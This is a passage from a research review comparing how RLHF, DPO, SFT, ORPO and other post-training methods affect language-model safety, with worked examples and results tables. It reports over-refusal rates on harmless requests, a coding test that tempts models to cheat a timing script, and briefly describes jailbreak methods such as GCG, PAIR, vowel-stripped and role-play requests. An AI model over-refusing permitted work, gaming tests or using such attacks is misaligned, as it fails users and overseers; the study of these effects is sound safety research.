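In the example, a reward difference of 1 means that raters prefer a blunt refusal to compliance 73% of the time. They have no preference between the two safe responses. To match the 73%, the model has to make a blunt refusal about 1.23 times as likely as compliance. To match the even split, it has to keep the safe responses at 1:3. The only three probabilities that meet both conditions and add up to 1 are again 0.17, 0.21 and 0.62.

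This derivation doesn't cover ORPO, which has no reference model in its objective.

### SFT depends on who wrote the answers

SFT can have the same target even though it uses neither a reward nor a penalty for drifting. If a developer samples 10,000 responses to the harmful request from the reference model and discards those that comply, about 1,000 blunt refusals and 3,000 helpful answers remain. A model that imitates these perfectly will comply with probability 0, refuse bluntly with probability 0.25 and give a helpful answer with probability 0.75.

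RLHF approaches these probabilities, which also keep the 1:3 ratio, as β shrinks towards zero. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proved a general version of this for pass-or-fail rewards. Of all the distributions that always pass, the one obtained by filtering a model's own samples has the smallest divergence from that model. SFT can therefore keep a model close to its starting point without an explicit penalty, provided the model wrote the training data.

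SFT and reinforcement learning overlap. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, analysed training in which a model writes responses, trains on them for S steps, weighting each by its reward, and then writes new ones. This is REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm, when S is 1, and it amounts to repeated rounds of SFT on the model's own better answers when S is large. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats ordinary SFT as the special case where every example has a reward of 1 and the data never change.

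But if other people wrote the answers and every answer is a blunt refusal, a model that imitates those answers perfectly will refuse bluntly every time.

| Training | Complies | Refuses bluntly | Answers safely and helpfully | Divergence from reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| RLHF or DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| SFT on the model's own safe answers | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
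| SFT on other people's blunt refusals | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

In this example the data matter more than the objective, because the two SFT models ended far apart despite having the same objective, while RLHF ended fairly close to SFT on filtered answers with a different one. An unsafe rate would not show the difference between the two SFT models, since neither ever complies.

### Constitutional methods change the judge

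The formula for π⋆ doesn't depend on where the reward came from. If a model that judges by written principles makes the same choices as human raters, π⋆ is the same. The model's scores don't have to match the raters', because Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a request leaves π⋆ unchanged.

The principles matter when they change the choices. Suppose the constitution discourages evasive answers and the reward for a blunt refusal falls to 0.5. The probabilities become 0.19 for complying, 0.09 for refusing bluntly and 0.72 for the helpful answer, so the ratio between the two safe responses is now about 1:8. Human raters applying the same standard would have the same effect. The original Constitutional AI experiments changed the starting model as well as the judge.

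Safety can enter the objective as a rule instead of a reward. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the RLHF objective but requires that no response be harmful. If both safe responses in the example earn equal rewards, the best solution gives the harmful response a probability of 0 and the safe ones 0.25 and 0.75, the same as SFT on the model's own safe answers.

### When preference pairs leave gaps

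Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and DPO have the same solution if training finds the exact optimum and the reward model can represent the same set of rewards as the language model. In practice, reward models give scores within a limited range, while the reward implied by DPO has no limit. This difference matters when the training pairs don't cover every response the language model might generate.

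In the example, DPO fixed the ratios between three responses. Suppose a fourth response, such as complying in another language, never appears in the pairs. A model that gives the fourth response half the time and divides the other half in the same ratios as before fits the pairs equally well. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that this kind of failure is possible even when DPO's implied rewards are almost exactly right for the responses the reference model gives. RLHF is better protected because it measures the divergence on what the trained model currently writes, so it penalises a drift towards the fourth response.

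Song and colleagues added that measurement to DPO and tested it on summarisation. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the divergence fell from 69 to 49, and GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 51% of the time, up from 44%.

DPO can also go wrong on the pairs it does cover, because its objective rewards making the better response more likely relative to the worse one, even if both become less likely. For example, training the example model only on pairs of the two safe responses, with the helpful answer preferred, could lower the probability of the blunt refusal from 0.10 to 0.01 and that of the helpful answer from 0.30 to 0.19. The helpful answer would go from 3 times as likely as the refusal to 19 times as likely, but the model would then comply 80% of the time.

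In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Most of the training pairs consisted of two refusals, and they traced the drop to pairs whose two responses the model represents similarly. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented the drop and worked better than adding an SFT term to the objective.

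### When there is too little data

More preference data helps every method, but Swamy and colleagues found evidence that RLHF makes better use of a limited amount. They trained two models to summarise text, both with the DPO objective. The first learned directly from a fixed set of human preferences. For the second, they trained a reward model on those same preferences, had the language model write 25 new summaries for each prompt, and trained it on the best and worst summaries, as scored by the reward model.

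The second procedure adds no information about what people want, and in theory it should give no advantage, yet it won by about 10 to 12 percentage points across different amounts of data. Swamy and colleagues think this is because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A few thousand comparisons might be enough to learn what a good summary looks like but not how to write it, and the reward model can then guide the rest of the training. With unlimited data, the advantage should disappear.

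Two tests of this explanation made writing a summary about as easy as judging one. The advantage shrank to about one point when the summaries were only two words long. It vanished when the score was a summary's overlap with a particular human-written text, because a judge would have to know that text and could therefore copy it out.

If Swamy and colleagues are right, RLHF's advantage over DPO should depend on the kind of safe behaviour a developer wants. A stock refusal is as easy to write as to recognise, so both methods should teach it about equally well. A helpful answer that stays within a complicated policy is much harder to write than to check, so RLHF might do better there. This remains a prediction, because Swamy and colleagues studied summaries, not refusals.

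### When the reward is wrong or training stops early

Small errors in the reward can have large effects when β is small. Suppose the reward model slightly overrates blunt refusals, scoring them 1.1 instead of 1. With β at 0.5, the ratio of blunt to helpful responses moves from 1:3 to about 1:2.5. With β at 0.05, it becomes about 2.5:1, so the model mostly refuses bluntly. SFT on filtered answers would be unaffected if the filter only checked whether an answer was safe. But SFT has the same weakness if the developer keeps only the highest-scoring answer from a large sample. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that larger samples raise the reward model's score but also the risk of exploiting its mistakes.

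Training may not preserve the 1:3 ratio even with a perfect reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising reward itself pushes a model towards a few responses, and that the penalty for drifting only counteracts this push and needs careful tuning. A strong penalty can work well on one task and badly on another. In experiments with a small Qwen model, *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports that a strong penalty preserved the variety of the model's solutions on one planning task and scored slightly better than an alternative method. On another task, the model trained with the same penalty solved only 21% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 82% for the alternative.

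Developers also rarely train a model to the optimum. Stopping early leaves it closer to the reference model, much as a larger β would. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping at a chosen divergence. The penalty raises the reward model's score for the same divergence but doesn't improve the quality that the score is meant to measure.

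Some developers change the reference model during training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes ProRL, which periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained, because the penalty otherwise grows until learning stalls. Each replacement lets the rewards multiply the probabilities again. In the example, a second round with β at 0.5 would reduce compliance from 17% to under 3%, the same as a single round with β at 0.25. Two training runs with the same reported β can therefore have quite different targets.

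### When the responses come from another model

Most comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning also change where the responses come from. A developer can use answers from a stronger model for SFT or DPO, but *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, warns against using them in standard reinforcement learning. The usual algorithms compare the probability of a response under the new and old versions of the model being trained, which is meaningless if a different model wrote the response.

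Shenfeld and colleagues separated the source of the responses from the training method. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. SFT and reinforcement learning reached similar scores on the new tasks, but SFT damaged the model's other abilities much more. The reinforcement learning runs had no explicit penalty for drifting from the original model, so such a penalty can't explain the difference.

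Reinforcement learning may have had an advantage because it used the model's own answers, or because it learned from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations of these features on the science questions. The two methods that used the model's own answers preserved more of its old abilities than the two that used outside answers, and learning from wrong answers made little difference between them. SFT did as well as reinforcement learning when it was used to imitate a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. In a toy task with handwritten digits, the researchers calculated which correct labels required the least change to the model, and SFT on those labels did better than reinforcement learning.

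*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about training models to reason more briefly. SFT on answers the model kept generating afresh shortened its reasoning without hurting accuracy. When the researchers sampled answers less often and trained on each fixed batch, the reasoning became only slightly shorter and accuracy fell substantially.

These experiments concern general abilities, but there is similar evidence for safety. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, applied DPO to six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the same 10,000 safety prompts and changing only the source of the responses. The attack success rate was lowest when each model generated both responses in a pair and a reward model ranked them. Using a stronger model's response as the preferred one and the trained model's own response as the rejected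 one gave some of the worst results. The source of the responses made almost no difference on tests of general ability.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the mixed pairs were too easy to tell apart. With GPT-4o's answers as the preferred responses, the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could easily separate preferred from rejected answers. The model could satisfy the objective by learning GPT-4o's style without learning what made an answer safe. Wang and colleagues measured attack success on only 100 prompts, so small differences between sources mean little. However, the advantage of a model's own responses appeared in all three model families.

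A model's own responses are limited to what the model already does. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour only in situations the model reaches. If the reference model gave a safe, helpful answer once in a million attempts, the developer would probably never sample one to reward, and multiplying its probability by 7.39 would make no practical difference. A few thousand examples written by people could make such answers common. The value of SFT therefore depends on what its examples add to what the model can already produce, as the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) argues. For a base model that almost never refuses, they may add a great deal.

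## With the base model and data held fixed, do the methods give the same safety?

A fair comparison of training methods would start each method from the same model, use the same prompts and answers, and test the resulting models in the same way. Five studies come close for some of the methods, but none includes a constitutional method. Three trained models to be safer, but the models had only 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. The other two trained models for ordinary work such as mathematics and measured how much safety they lost. That is a different question, since a method that teaches refusals well could still be poor at preserving them.

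### Familiar and unfamiliar requests

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* compared PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO on copies of the same SFT model, Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow ordinary instructions. KTO is a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. All four methods used the same ordinary preference data and the same set of about 10,800 examples from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Each safety example has one safe and one unsafe answer.

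A larger model then judged whether each finished model gave harmful help where a reference answer did not. Its safety judgements matched those of human annotators 98.4% of the time. The table shows how often the models gave harmful help on new requests from PKU-SafeRLHF and on two datasets not used in training.

| Training after SFT | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
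| None, but best of 16 answers | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

The best and worst of the four methods were less than six percentage points apart on familiar requests but almost 50 points apart on DataAdvisor. All four started from the same SFT model and used the same data, so differences in model or data can't explain the gap.

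The researchers label the first row SFT, but that model had seen no safety data, which they acknowledge is a non-standard choice. Its very poor safety result is the starting point for the other models and doesn't show how well SFT on safe answers would have worked.

For the second row, the SFT model wrote 16 answers to each request, and the reward model from the PPO run picked the best. This barely helped, although PPO reached 0.4% on DataAdvisor with the same reward model. One reason is that the researchers sampled at a low temperature, which makes a model's answers nearly identical, so the reward model had little to choose from. At a higher temperature, the second row's figure fell to 73.9%. Another reason is that picking the best of 16 answers can't raise a model's KL divergence from its starting point above about 1.8, whereas the researchers let PPO's go up to 6. The reward model only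 helped much once training had moved the language model far from its starting point.

It is less clear why KTO and ORPO did so badly on unfamiliar requests. The researchers suspect the SFT term in ORPO's objective, but KTO has no such term and still gave harmful help on more than a third of the DataAdvisor requests. Part of the reason may be KTO's β, which was 0.5 compared with 0.1 for DPO. A larger β keeps a model closer to its reference model, which here gave harmful help 91% of the time.

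Nguyen and colleagues compared three other training methods: plain SFT, SFT on written reasoning, and ORPO. They applied each to three base models with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. The first two columns of figures below are attack success rates, and the last is the over-refusal rate on XSTest.

| Base model | Training | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Over-refusal |
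|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 33.3% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
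| | SFT with reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

For Qwen3-8B, the methods performed almost equally on StrongREJECT. The SFT model gave harmful help with 31 of the 420 requests, the reasoning model with 18 and the ORPO model with 16. On WildJailbreak, which has 2,000 adversarial requests, the ORPO model gave harmful help about half as often as each of the other two. For Llama and Gemma, the methods differed widely even on StrongREJECT.

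The near-tie for Qwen arose because Qwen had little to gain on the kinds of request where plain SFT fell short on the other two base models. Nguyen and colleagues used 60 StrongREJECT prompts in each of seven forms. One form asks directly, two disguise the text by removing its vowels or substituting letters, and the rest wrap the request in something like a role-play or an encyclopedia article. Before safety training, Qwen gave harmful help with over 70% of the disguised requests, but with fewer than a fifth of all the others. By contrast, Llama still gave harmful help with 65% of the role-play requests even after SFT. ORPO did not fully fix Qwen's weakness on disguised text, and requests without vowels account for 11 of the ORPO model's 16 failures.

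Differences in training data may also explain part of ORPO's lead. The two SFT versions were trained on 16,000 ordinary requests and 4,000 from the safety dataset BeaverTails. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues matched the 4,000 safety requests with pairs in the original dataset, which gave them 11,179 training prompts. That is too few to include all the ordinary requests, so safety requests must have made up a larger share of ORPO's training data. ORPO was also the only method trained on bad answers. Comparing it with SFT on just the preferred answers from its pairs would have shown how much the bad answers contributed.

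### The price in refused harmless requests

Plain SFT gave all three base models their highest attack success rate on StrongREJECT and also their highest over-refusal rate, so ORPO didn't beat it simply by refusing more of everything. Qwen refused 62.4% of harmless requests after SFT and 32.0% after ORPO.

Choosing between ORPO and SFT with reasoning is harder. For Llama, ORPO was better on all three measures. For Gemma, ORPO almost eliminated harmful help but refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. SFT with reasoning refused fewer than 1% of the harmless requests but gave harmful help with 38.6% of the WildJailbreak requests. Whether these two Gemma models are equally safe depends on how a developer weighs the two kinds of mistake. A company building a tool for security researchers, who often ask alarming questions for good reasons, might well reject the ORPO version.

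By contrast, the four methods in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* hardly differed in false refusals. At the low temperature, none refused more than 2.2% of harmless requests on any of the three main instruction-following tests. But those requests were ordinary instructions, which rarely trigger refusals, so the four models might have differed more on XSTest.

Models can also refuse equally often but differ in the quality of their refusals, which an unsafe rate doesn't measure. On DataAdvisor, the DPO and PPO models both avoided harmful help almost every time. The judge also checked whether a refusal explained the consequences or pointed to a safe alternative as well as the reference answer did. DPO's refusals met that standard 56% of the time and PPO's 22%. The researchers link this difference to DPO's tendency to produce long answers, which counted against it on ordinary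 requests.

### Imitating answers or learning from a reward

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, measured the trade-off between safety and refusal. They trained a model five times with each method, varying the share of harmful requests in the prompts from 10% to 90%. This gives each method a curve instead of a single score, and one method is better than another if it refuses fewer harmless requests at the same level of safety.

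They started from a small chat model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, gave it a short round of SFT, and then compared four kinds of further training on the same 2,000 prompts with matched computation:

- SFT on reasoning and answers written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model
- DPO with an added SFT term, also with reasoning
- reinforcement learning without reasoning, with written reasoning left out of the first round of SFT as well
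- reinforcement learning with reasoning, which is the researchers' own method, TARS

The reward in both reinforcement learning versions came from a safety score on harmful requests and a helpfulness score on harmless ones.

Reinforcement learning with reasoning had the best curve. Reinforcement learning without reasoning beat SFT with reasoning, so reasoning did not make up for the difference in training. The effect of the prompts also depended on the method. A larger share of harmful requests made the reinforcement learning models safer and more inclined to refuse, but it had little effect on the SFT and DPO models.

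Which method resisted better depended on the attack. SFT with reasoning was more resistant than reinforcement learning without reasoning to GCG, in which an attacker uses the model's weights to search for a string of characters that will make it comply. The order was reversed for PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language until a version works.

Kim and colleagues attribute the GCG result to the format of the responses. The attack sometimes made a reasoning model write a harmful answer in place of its reasoning, but the model then wrote a safe final answer. A model without reasoning gives only one answer, so it couldn't recover this way. However, the researchers scored only the text after the reasoning, so a user who could see the whole response might not have thought it safe.

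TARS and SFT with reasoning can be compared more directly, because both produce models that reason before answering. With an even mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, the PAIR attack succeeded 5.6% of the time against TARS and 27.0% against SFT with reasoning. The GCG attack succeeded 7.2% and 17.3% of the time, respectively. These figures count only responses in which the reasoning ended properly.

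These gaps can't be attributed to the objective alone, because the SFT model imitated DeepSeek-R1 while the reinforcement learning models learned from their own responses. In DPO experiments by Wang and colleagues that kept the objective the same, training on a model's own responses gave the lowest attack success rate. The comparison may also favor the researchers' own method. They chose a light first round of SFT because a heavier one had made their method work less well, and the competing methods with reasoning had to start from the same lightly trained model. The researchers did try other settings for SFT and DPO, but these didn't solve the problems they had found.

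### Keeping safety during other training

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six objectives for fine-tuning chat models, which already refuse many harmful requests, on mathematics, engineering, law or cybersecurity. Three were SFT, DPO and ORPO, and a fourth added a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The other two changed the prompts. Conditional fine-tuning puts a marker such as "safe" before each prompt. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half the training prompts, in the hope that the model will learn to misbehave only when asked.

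With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the attack success rate depended mostly on the starting model, and the choice of objective made little difference. Between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens, the rate differed by objective. On mathematics, SFT and DPO made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct steadily easier to attack, while ORPO gave the lowest attack success rate.

ORPO's protection came with weaker performance in mathematics. After 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the mathematics test problems. The model trained with inoculation prompting had an attack success rate of 9.3% and solved 73.5%. Some of ORPO's apparent safety may come from having learned less of the new task.

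The six objectives also differ much less when their results are averaged over all amounts of training. On engineering, law and cybersecurity, their averages were within two percentage points of each other, and their confidence intervals overlapped. On mathematics, ORPO had the lowest average at 6.8%, SFT averaged 8.5%, and the version with the drift penalty had the highest at 11.5%. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that such a penalty limits the damage.

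The data also differed slightly between objectives. Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe answers among the rejected responses for DPO and ORPO, so those two received some safety training along with the new task. This can't fully explain ORPO's result, because DPO received the same safety training and did about as badly as SFT. The DPO formula in their paper also leaves out the reference model. If their code did too, they did not test standard DPO.

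The objectives grouped differently when Vennemeyer and colleagues tested the models for narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic traits. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of mathematics, models trained with SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting agreed more often with statements reflecting these traits, while ORPO and the drift penalty produced no significant change. Inoculation prompting thus resembled ORPO under attack but SFT on the personality questions. Under most objectives, scores on most tests of toxicity, truthfulness and gender bias stayed largely stable.

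*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which rewards a model only when its answer can be shown to be correct, as in a mathematics problem. The paper compared each model's responses to five sets of harmful requests before and after training. On average, SFT raised the share of harmful responses by about 25 percentage points, and reinforcement learning lowered it by about three.

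This result is less decisive than it looks because other teams trained the two SFT models on their own data. Both SFT models started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but only one of Cho and colleagues' six reinforcement learning models did, so the fairest comparison is between those three. The table gives their rates of harmful responses on BeaverTails, the largest of the five sets.

| Model | Training | Harmful responses |
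|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Starting model | 9.9% |
| Cho and colleagues' 32B model | Reinforcement learning | 15.7% |
| OpenThinker-32B | SFT | 27.5% |
| s1.1-32B | SFT | 50.3% |

Reinforcement learning still did the least damage to safety here, but it did some. The overall average fell because of two runs that started from a specialised mathematics model, which gave harmful responses to 63% of the BeaverTails requests before any further training. In the other four runs, the harmful response rate on BeaverTails rose by 0.6 to 5.8 points. The two SFT models ended 23 points apart despite having the same objective and starting model, so the data or the training settings must have made a large difference.

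Cho and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect reinforcement learning to preserve safety. Their objective is the RLHF objective with correctness as the reward, so the best solution again multiplies each response's probability by w = exp(reward/β) and rescales. Let s be 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The share of safe responses is the average of s before training and the average of s × w divided by the average of w afterwards. The difference between the two is:

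change in safety = Cov(s, w) / average of w

The covariance and the average are both computed over the reference model's responses. If correct and incorrect responses are equally likely to be safe, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

However, a mathematics reward never scores answers to harmful requests, so the ideal solution would leave the model's behaviour on those requests unchanged. But a real network uses the same weights for mathematics and for refusals, so training on one can disturb the other, as it apparently did in the 32B model.

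### When the scores agree

In these studies, the methods give similar safety mainly on requests like those in the training data, after a small amount of training, or with a base model that already resists most of the test attacks. This agreement is weak evidence for a shared cause because these conditions leave little room for the methods to differ. If four models all give harmful help less than 8% of the time, for example, their rates can't be far apart. The methods differ more on unfamiliar requests and after longer training, and two models that both resist attacks well can still differ in over-refusal.

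The methods differ in safety, but their ranking varies between studies. ORPO had the lowest attack success rates in the study by Nguyen and colleagues and, after enough training, in the one by Vennemeyer and colleagues, but it was the weakest of the four methods in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. This is partly because Nguyen and colleagues compared ORPO only with two forms of SFT. The starting model may also matter. Their ORPO runs began from base models, as ORPO's inventors intended, whereas the LLaMA-7B run began from a model that had already been through SFT.

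The results don't all fit the explanation that any method that learns from bad answers will beat SFT, and that DPO and PPO make better use of those answers than ORPO does. DPO did no better than SFT in the experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues, even with unsafe answers among its rejected responses, and it behaved much like SFT in the study by Kim and colleagues. It kept pace with reinforcement learning only in the LLaMA-7B experiments.

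The four LLaMA-7B models differed widely in safety on DataAdvisor despite sharing a base model and safety data. Something about the methods therefore mattered, though it could have been a setting such as β rather than the objective itself. The strongest evidence for a shared cause comes from DPO and PPO, which should match in theory. They stayed within about five points of each other on all three sets of harmful requests, although their refusals were noticeably different.

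## Which stage of a full training pipeline makes the model safe?

Most of the experiments so far gave a small model one kind of training at a time. Developers of commercial models use several kinds in sequence, with new data at each stage. They can study such a pipeline as Jacobson and colleagues studied cognitive therapy, by leaving out a stage and measuring how the results change.

### Gemini with supervised fine-tuning alone

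In 2026, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind ran a test of this kind on two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They started from the pretrained version of each model, fine-tuned it on Gemini's own SFT data, and stopped there. They then compared these models with the production versions, which had gone through the later stages too, including reinforcement learning. The comparison used four kinds of test:

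- short dilemmas adapted from the auditing tool Petri, with a model judging how often Gemini made the wrong decision and how often it seemed aware of the test
- harmful requests, and harmless requests that look harmful
- a programming task that gives the model a chance to cheat, in which it has to speed up a solution while a script that it can't edit does the timing
- 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio, with models checking Gemini's reasoning and responses for several kinds of bad behaviour

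The SFT-only models and the production models got very similar results throughout. The team concluded that pretraining and SFT together, not reinforcement learning, seem to cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour. They had expected otherwise, and now plan to intervene at the SFT stage. They warn against applying the finding to other model families and say it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

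This is good evidence about the later stages, because the two versions of each model share a base model and SFT data. It can't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. The team also didn't test a version with reinforcement learning but no SFT, so reinforcement learning might have made the models about as safe if it had come first.

Similar totals can also hide changes that cancel out. For example, reinforcement learning on programming tasks might make a model more likely to cheat, and later safety training might reverse that effect. Removing both stages would then leave the score unchanged, while removing only the safety training would make it worse.

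The user prompts are the weakest part of the comparison, because Google DeepMind thinks many of the responses its judges flagged were fine. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of every model's responses, true misbehavior rates of 0.1% and 0.3% will show up as roughly 2.1% and 2.3%, so a model that misbehaves three times as often as another will look almost the same.

### Reinforcement learning can arrive through the data

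Reinforcement learning can still influence a model whose own training leaves out that stage. Suppose a developer uses it to teach an older model to decline the wifi request and offer help with the user's own network instead. The developer then uses thousands of the older model's answers as SFT examples for a new model. The new model learns the same behaviour by imitation, without ever receiving a reward. Shenfeld and colleagues showed that this can work in experiments with science questions.

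If Gemini's SFT examples came from such a model, the Google DeepMind result would mean that developers needn't repeat reinforcement learning for every new model, but not that it was never needed. Google DeepMind does not say who or what wrote the examples, so both readings remain possible. Repeating the test with responses written by people would be one way to decide between them.

Developers of open models disclose more, and their disclosures suggest that this kind of inheritance is common. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI trained even the base version of its open model OLMo 3 on instruction data and on reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote. Much of that reasoning was about mathematics and programming, so it may not have taught the model to refuse anything. But a base model trained this way has already absorbed some of the results of other companies' post-training.

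### OLMo 3 after each stage

The Allen Institute released the OLMo 3 7B checkpoint from every training stage, so outsiders can see where its safety changed. Two branches of training start from the same base model. The Instruct branch produces a model that answers directly, and the Think branch produces one that reasons first. Each branch goes through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* tested all of these checkpoints on 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the final answers. The table gives the unsafe rates.

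| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

In both branches, nearly all the improvement came during SFT. DPO then made the model less safe on both sets of requests, and reinforcement learning usually recovered part of the loss. Only the Think model ended up safer than it had been after SFT, and only on SORRY-Bench.

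Some of these differences are too small to interpret. A second run of the Instruct SFT checkpoint with the same settings gave an unsafe rate of 3.9% on SORRY-Bench instead of 3.0%, a difference as large as the whole change from SFT to the finished model. On AILuminate, the second run gave 5.4% instead of 4.8%. The finished model's 9.8% is well above both, so the later stages probably made it less safe on AILuminate requests.

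How much of the improvement from SFT survived on SORRY-Bench also depends on the judge. According to the benchmark's own judge, which marks whether a response fulfils the request, the Instruct model fulfilled 14.2% of the harmful requests after SFT and 24.1% at the end of training. SFT brought the largest improvement under both judges.

### Why checkpoints are weaker evidence than a removal

The SFT and DPO stages differed in much more than their objectives, so comparing them doesn't show that SFT is a better way to make a model safe. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which followed the OLMo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million examples for SFT and 150,000 pairs for DPO. One safety dataset, CoCoNot, supplied 10,957 of the SFT examples but only 2,203 of the pairs.

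The stages also used very different learning rates, which set the size of each update to the model's weights. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, reran the OLMo 3 stages with a learning rate 80 times higher for SFT than for DPO. With 14 times as many examples and much larger updates, SFT had far more opportunity to change the model, regardless of its objective.

SFT may also look more effective than it is because it comes first, a problem Rehm thought could affect components of therapy too. After SFT, the Instruct model gave only about 13 unsafe responses to the 436 SORRY-Bench requests, so no later stage could have improved the score by more than three percentage points. Reinforcement learning can make a large difference when it comes first. OLMo 3 models trained with it directly from the base model had unsafe rates from 10.3% to 55.7%, depending on the training tasks.

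A controlled test of a training stage would remove only that stage and keep the base model, the safety data and the amount of training the same. The Gemini test comes much closer to this than the OLMo 3 checkpoints do, although OLMo 3 is far better documented.

However, order can't explain why safety got worse after SFT. The same thing had happened in an earlier Allen Institute project. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) put Meta's Llama 3.1 base models through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Their paper, *Tülu 3*, reports the average score on six safety tests after each stage, where higher scores are safer.

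| Model size | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70 billion parameters | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 405 billion parameters | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

Safety and related refusal prompts made up about 12% of the SFT prompts and about 15% of the DPO pool, so a shortage of safety data doesn't explain the drop after DPO. The reinforcement learning stage had no such prompts because it rewarded only correct mathematics and precise instruction following. Between the end of SFT and the end of training, the 8-billion-parameter model's average across all tests, including safety, rose from 60.6 to 65.1. Lambert and colleagues had held-out tests for every skill except safety, so they may have fitted their choice of data to these particular safety tests.

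One possible explanation is that the later stages make a model more willing to help with everything. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found some support for this in OLMo 3 7B. They built pairs of nearly identically worded harmful and harmless requests and translated them into dozens of languages. On one of their two test sets, the attack success rate outside English rose from 5.6% after SFT to 15.1% for the finished Instruct model. Over the same stages, the model's refusal rate on harmless English requests fell from 45.5% to 12.9%. The SFT checkpoint's low attack success rate therefore came partly from a general reluctance to answer.

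Another test supports the opposite conclusion. On OR-Bench, a large set of supposedly harmless requests, the SFT checkpoint refused only 10.1% and the finished model refused 52.5%. Neuwinger and colleagues judged about a fifth of the requests to be harmful, but that is too few to explain the whole increase.

### The same stages with different data

Neuwinger and colleagues also compared several model families before and after post-training, and concluded that models acquire most of their safety when developers train them to follow instructions. Three of the families include a checkpoint between SFT and the finished model. In the table, AyaRT measures how often harmful requests in several languages succeed, PolyTox measures toxic text, and OR-Bench measures how often the model refuses harmless requests. Lower is better in every column. Apertus is a family of open models.

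| Model | Stage | AyaRT | PolyTox | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Base | 12.2 | 45.9 | 2.1 |
| | After SFT | 1.7 | 7.8 | 81.7 |
| | Finished | 0.7 | 4.7 | 82.6 |
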